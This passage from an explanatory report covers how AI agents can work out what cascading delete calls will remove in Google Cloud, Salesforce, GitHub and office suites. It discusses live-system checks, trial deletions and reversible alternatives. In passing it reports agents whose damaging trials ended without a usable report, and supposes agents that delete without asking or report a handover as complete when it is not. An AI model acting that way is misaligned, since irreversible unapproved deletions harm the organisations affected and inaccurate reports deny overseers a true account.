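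Kaya and colleagues compared the actual damage with what the agents reported afterwards. At least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable report, usually because the agent reached its turn limit before writing one. The agents never had to say beforehand what a command would delete, so the trials can't show whether an agent expected the loss and accepted it or didn't foresee it.

Documentation can help an agent write a call correctly without improving its knowledge of the call's effects. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models write calls to AWS and Azure. For rarely used calls, documentation raised GPT-4o's share of valid calls from 39 to 48 per cent. A call counted as valid if it had the right name and inputs, regardless of its effects. An agent could therefore score higher after reading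 a page that shows how to write a delete request, even if the page doesn't mention the contents that would be deleted.

### The missing experiment

*World of Workflows* tests predictions made without any description of the rules, while the emulator study tests how well a model can turn documentation into correct responses. The studies used different platforms and models, and a correct response to a delete call may not mention what else the call removed, so the difference between 22 per cent and 11 out of 12 can't be attributed to documentation. CascadeBench fairly compares performance with and without the rules, but it covers updates rather than deletions and uses a customer's own code.

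None of these studies gives a model the vendor's documentation for a cascading deletion, asks what the call will remove, and then makes the call to find out. Such an experiment could use test containers with known contents and vary what the model sees:

| The model receives | What its predictions would measure |
|---|---|
| Only the name and inputs of the call | what it remembers from training |
| The reference page as well | the value of the page an agent is most likely to read |
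| The guide page as well | the value of the warnings written for administrators |
| An inventory and the local settings as well | how well it can apply the rules to a particular container |

The model would have to list each item it expected to lose, state how long the item would be recoverable, and mark anything it couldn't determine. For the building site, a perfect answer in the last row would list all 72 dependent records. In the second row, the model couldn't know how many there were, so a good answer would give the number as unknown. A model that confidently answered "none" should score worse than one that answered "unknown".

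The experiment would need some calls that fail when the container isn't empty, or a model could score well by always predicting a cascade. It would also need an invented platform alongside the real ones, as in CascadeBench, because GitHub's warning about private forks may be in a leading model's training data. The researchers could check the containers immediately after the call and again at each documented deadline. For a Google Cloud project, they would try to restore one copy on day 8 and another shortly before day 30.

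They should also record whether a prediction changes what the agent does. An agent that correctly predicted the loss of all 72 records and deleted the site without asking anyone would do as much damage as one that predicted nothing. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines agents that receive a forecast of an action's consequences before deciding whether to take it. The study separates forecast accuracy from whether the agent bases its decision on the forecast. The forecasts were unreliable for serious risks, especially several steps ahead.

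## Checks on the live system before the call

An agent can learn from documentation what rule a delete call follows, but it has to query the live system to find out which items the rule will apply to. This is easy on some platforms. In Google Cloud, one search lists most of what a project contains, but before deleting a user from an office suite, an agent has to check each service separately.

### Listing the contents of a Google Cloud project

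Google Cloud's Cloud Asset Inventory keeps a searchable list of each customer's resources. Google Cloud's *Search for resources* gives a command that lists the resources in a project. The results are metadata, such as each resource's name and location, so an agent that finds a storage bucket needs another query to learn which files are in it.

The API returns at most 500 results at a time, with a token for requesting the next page. Some of Google's sample programs read only the first page. An agent that copied one of them could report 500 resources for a project that holds 3,000.

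Google rejects the search request unless the agent has permission to search the whole project, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Asset API . v1*. With that permission, the agent can find even resources it has no permission to open, according to Google Cloud's *package asset*, which covers an earlier version of the API. A missing permission should therefore produce an error instead of an incomplete list.

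The list can also be incomplete because, as Google warns, not all resources can be searched. Google Cloud's *Cloud Asset Inventory release notes* show that Google was still adding resource types in May 2026. If a search finds no resources of a certain type, the agent should check that the inventory covers that type before concluding that the project has none.

Recent changes may also be missing. Google Cloud's *Asset types* says that almost all updates appear within minutes and that the inventory can miss one in rare cases. But for some services, including Cloud SQL (databases) and Secret Manager (passwords and keys), Google updates the inventory only every 7 hours, or later if an update fails. If a developer creates a database at 9 a.m. and the agent searches the inventory at 11 a.m., the database may not appear. The agent can avoid this by querying Cloud SQL directly.

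The inventory can also show how resources relate to each other, such as which virtual machines belong to a group. Google Cloud offers this feature only to customers with Gemini Cloud Assist or one of the two higher tiers of its security product. For a project shutdown, the most useful relationships would be those between resources inside the project and resources outside it, since everything inside will be deleted anyway.

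### Google's warnings about important projects

A list of resources doesn't show whether anyone uses them. Google's change risk recommendations, which warn customers about risky changes to important resources, give some evidence of use. Google Cloud's *Change risk recommendations* says that Google judges a project's importance from its API calls, network traffic, use of Google's services and billing, and that the usage period is 30 days. Melnyk and Wang (2023) write in *Active Assist change risk recommenders* that a machine-learning model identifies the resources with the most usage and dependencies relative to others in the same organization.

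Both parts of this method can miss projects that matter. A project that calculates the company's taxes every April could look unimportant in October. A small ordering tool could rank low in an organization with thousands of busier projects, even if one department can't work without it.

An agent can request the recommendations through the Recommender API. If Google considers the project important, the response includes advice not to delete it, the reasons (such as high usage) and the usage figures behind them, but not a list of the project's resources.

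Whether anyone sees the warning depends on how they delete the project:

| Route | What Google documents |
|---|---|
| Console | a warning appears automatically if the user has permission to see the recommendations |
| Command line | a check runs only if the caller adds the "recommend" flag |
| Direct API call | no check on the delete method; the caller can query Recommender first |

Google has described the command-line check in two conflicting ways. Melnyk and Wang wrote in October 2023 that the command would abort if the deletion was unsafe, but Google Cloud's *gcloud beta projects delete*, updated in May 2026, says only that the flag adds a warning to the prompt. The newer description is safer to rely on. If it is correct, a script that answers prompts automatically could delete the project despite the warning.

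Google can also flag a risky deletion after it has happened. Google Cloud's *Recent change recommendations* describes alerts about important projects that someone has just deleted. An alert could prompt an owner to restore the project before Cloud Storage starts deleting its data, perhaps after 7 days. But somebody has to look for the alerts, because Google doesn't write them to the customer's logs unless an administrator turns on that logging.

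Melnyk and Inamov (2021), in *Introducing Unattended Project Recommender*, describe another Google tool, which ranks an organization's projects by usage and suggests removing the least active. They acknowledge that some projects have little activity by design, such as one that exists only to hold a sign-in token for other programs. An agent that deleted every suggested project could lock those programs out. If a project has high usage but no active owner, the tool recommends finding a new owner instead of deleting it.

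### Relationships and counts in Salesforce

In Salesforce, the agent first needs to know which relationships cascade. It can find out with the describe call, which returns information about an object and every other object that links to it. For each link, Salesforce's *DescribeSObjectResult* lists two properties:

- "cascadeDelete" is true if deleting the parent also deletes the child.
- "restrictedDelete" is true if a child that refers to the parent prevents the parent's deletion.

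If both are false, the child should survive. Salesforce's *Factors that Affect Data Access* recommends checking these relationships "if you want to be sure what will be deleted".

The result for one object covers only the objects directly linked to it. To find the defects at a building site, the agent has to describe Site, see that deletion cascades to inspections, and then describe Inspection. It continues until it finds no more cascading children, as in the fan-out procedure, but it follows types of record instead of individual records.

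Salesforce defines the cascade property differently for its Tooling API, which developers use to inspect a customer's configuration. According to Salesforce's *RelationshipInfo*, from the documentation for a release still in preview, a true value means that nobody can delete the parent until all its child records are gone. An agent that believed this might send the delete call as a test, expecting Salesforce to refuse it, and delete the site and all its inspections.

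The Tooling API definition is probably a mistake. The same entry says the property corresponds to the Cascade setting, which deletes children, and Salesforce's *ChildRelationship Class* agrees with the describe call.

The describe call can also overstate what a deletion will remove, because Salesforce blocks some deletions even where the relationship cascades. For example, nobody can delete an account that has either active contracts or contacts who can use the Customer Portal.

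Next, the agent needs to count the records. Salesforce's *Record Count* describes a quick way to get the total for each object, but the totals are cached, so they may be out of date, and they cover the whole company instead of one site. A count query is accurate and can cover a single site, but it counts only the records that the agent's user can see.

That count is a minimum, because a cascade through a lookup also deletes records the agent can't see, as Own Data's *How Cascade Delete Can Put Your Salesforce Data at Risk* confirms. The company can get a complete count by running the query as a user with Salesforce's "View All Records" permission for the object, which does not itself grant delete access.

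### GitHub forks and office accounts

GitHub has an API call that lists a repository's forks. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for forks* says a fine-grained access token needs permission to read the repository's metadata. Without this permission, the call works only for public resources. An agent with the wrong token might therefore see none of the forks of the private "orders" repository. It should confirm that its token covers private repositories before concluding from an empty list that there are no forks.

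Forks can have forks of their own, so the agent should repeat the query for each one it finds. A fork's full name includes the account that owns it, so the agent would know to ask Priya about her payment screen.

No single query appears to list everything a Google Workspace or Microsoft 365 user owns. Microsoft Graph's "ownedObjects" query returns directory items, such as groups and registered applications, but not mail or files. Google's Data Transfer API lists applications, not the data in them.

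The agent has to build the inventory one service at a time. For Marta, it would look for Drive files that she shared, secondary calendars, future meetings and groups with no other owner. It would then check her mailbox, OneDrive and automated flows in Microsoft 365. An administrator who can delete her account may not have given the agent access to all of these, so when the agent asks for approval, it should list the services it couldn't search.

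### An estimate for one building site

Suppose the construction company asks an agent on Monday 12 October 2026 to delete a finished site, Mill Lane, from Salesforce. The site has 12 inspections and 60 defects, as in the earlier example. The company also keeps injury reports, vans and invoices in Salesforce and links them to sites through lookups.

The agent starts with the describe call and follows each cascading relationship downwards. It then counts the records that belong to Mill Lane:

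| Object | Cascades? | Blocks deletion? | Records the agent can see | Expected fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | yes | no | 12 | deleted |
| Defect | yes, from Inspection | no | 60 | deleted |
| Injury report | yes | no | 0 | any hidden reports deleted |
| Van | no | no | 3 | kept, with the link cleared |
| Invoice | no | yes | 0 | none visible to block the call |

The zero for injury reports needs checking, because the company restricts who can see those reports. The cached total shows 46 injury reports across the company, but the agent's query finds 40. About 6 may be hidden, and the agent can't tell which sites they belong to. If the cached total is accurate, the call will delete between 72 and 78 dependent records.

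The agent also finds that the oldest inspection is from 2024. It checks the Recycle Bin for inspections already deleted from the site, because deleting the site would make those unrecoverable, and finds none.

The company would have until 27 October, the end of Salesforce's 15-day recovery period, to restore the site with its inspections and defects. Injury reports deleted through a lookup are less certain to return with the site, so the agent treats them as unrecoverable.

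A deletion's effects on other systems remain unknown. The describe call shows whether an object supports triggers, but not whether the company has written any, so it wouldn't reveal the trigger in the earlier example that cancels inspectors' bookings when someone deletes a site.

The agent can now put a specific request to a manager:

> Deleting Mill Lane will also delete 12 inspections from 2024 or later and their 60 defects, which we can restore until 27 October. It may permanently delete up to about 6 injury reports that I can't see. I also can't tell whether it will change anything in other systems, such as inspectors' bookings. Should I delete Mill Lane?

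A manager who knows that the company must keep inspections for seven years would say no. If the agent asked only "Delete Mill Lane?", the same manager might agree because work there has finished.

### Trial deletions

An agent can also test its predictions in a separate test account. It creates a similar container, lists what it expects to lose, deletes the container and compares the result with its list to find any losses it didn't predict.

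A run of trials without a surprise gives some reassurance, and it is possible to calculate how much. Let p be the chance that a deletion produces a surprise. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation uses the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

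| Trials with no surprise | Approximate bound (3/n) | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

After ten clean trials, therefore, about one deletion in four could still bring a surprise. After 30 clean trials, a company that deletes 50 leavers' accounts a year could still have surprises with about 5 of them.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the deletions the agent will make later. Software usually gives the same result for the same input, so deleting ten identical copies of a site is closer to one trial than to ten. The agent should vary the containers, for example by including sites with and without vans, invoices and injury reports.

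The bound also fails if the test account lacks the settings or integrations of the live system (production). Suppose deleting a site in the test account only clears the link from its injury reports, but in production it deletes the reports too. Thirty trials in the test account could pass without a surprise and give a bound of 10 per cent. If 20 per cent of the company's real sites have injury reports, an agent relying on those trials would be surprised by at least 20 per cent of its deletions. More trials in the same account would lower the bound without making it more accurate.

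Companies also often leave test accounts disconnected from their booking, payment and email systems so that tests don't send real messages. A trial deletion in a test account therefore can't show that deleting a site cancels an inspector's visit.

Results from production avoid this problem, but collecting them means risking harm to live systems. Melnyk and Inamov quote a security officer at the sports retailer Decathlon, who said the company had deleted its first 775 projects using Google's tool for finding abandoned projects and "no one complained". If a complaint counts as a surprise, the upper bound on the surprise rate is 3/775, or about 0.4 per cent.

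That figure applies only to projects like the ones Decathlon deleted, which the tool had identified as unused. It also measures complaints, not losses. The officer didn't say how long the company had waited, and a department that needs its files once a year might not have noticed yet. Google published the quotation to promote the tool, so Decathlon's experience may not be typical.

### Safer substitutes for deletion

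Often the agent can do something reversible first and delete later, or not at all. Each substitute leaves something exposed that deletion would have removed:

| Substitute | What it achieves | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a user | the person can't sign in, and the company keeps the data | files the user shared normally stay shared; the licence may still cost money |
| Archive a repository | the code, issues and wiki become read-only | people with access can still read and fork the code |
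| Transfer ownership, then delete | transferred items survive | anything the transfer doesn't cover; private files may become visible to the new owner |
| Disable a service account before deleting it | programs can't use the identity | someone can enable it again, with its old permissions |

Suspending a user doesn't help much if the aim is to stop outsiders reading documents that the person shared with them.

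Archiving a repository likewise doesn't hide a password in the code. GitHub's *Archiving repositories* says that permissions also become read-only. If an agent archives "orders" and then needs to remove Lena's access, it may first have to unarchive the repository, so it is better to settle who has access before archiving.

A transfer can leave related records with the old owner. In Salesforce, giving an account a new owner doesn't change the owner of its contracts, so a program has to transfer each contract separately. An agent that checked only the account could report a complete handover while the contracts still belonged to the person who had left.

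Google recommends disabling a service account before deleting it, because a deleted one is hard to restore. Disabling also tests whether anything depends on the account. If a nightly export fails, an administrator can re-enable the account the next morning, and the company has lost one export. The agent should wait at least as long as the longest gap between uses before deleting the account, so a week is too short for a program that runs once a month.

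Suspending or archiving something is a weaker test of whether anyone depends on it, because most of its contents stay available. Marta's colleagues could still open her payroll spreadsheet while her account was suspended, and nobody would notice a problem until Google deleted the spreadsheet. The agent would learn more by checking who had recently opened her shared files.

### Changes between the check and the call

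The contents of a container can change while the agent waits for approval. Suppose the agent counts Mill Lane's 12 inspections at 10 a.m., a colleague adds another at 2 p.m., and the manager approves the deletion at 4 p.m. The call will then remove 13 inspections, although the manager approved the deletion of 12.

The agent can repeat its queries immediately before the call and ask again if anything has changed. This works for the Salesforce count, but not for a Cloud SQL database that isn't in Google's inventory yet. Repeating the search could return the same outdated list, so the agent has to query the database service directly.

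Preventing changes is safer where the platform allows it. Archiving a repository before counting its issues stops anyone from adding more. Archiving doesn't stop people from forking it, so the agent still needs to list the forks again just before deleting the repository.

A final check can't find dependencies that the platform has no record of. For example, a supplier's program might download a price list from a storage bucket every night. The inventory would list the bucket, and the project's network traffic might show that something uses it, but neither would show that the supplier can't send invoices without the price list. The agent could ask the bucket's owner who downloads the file.
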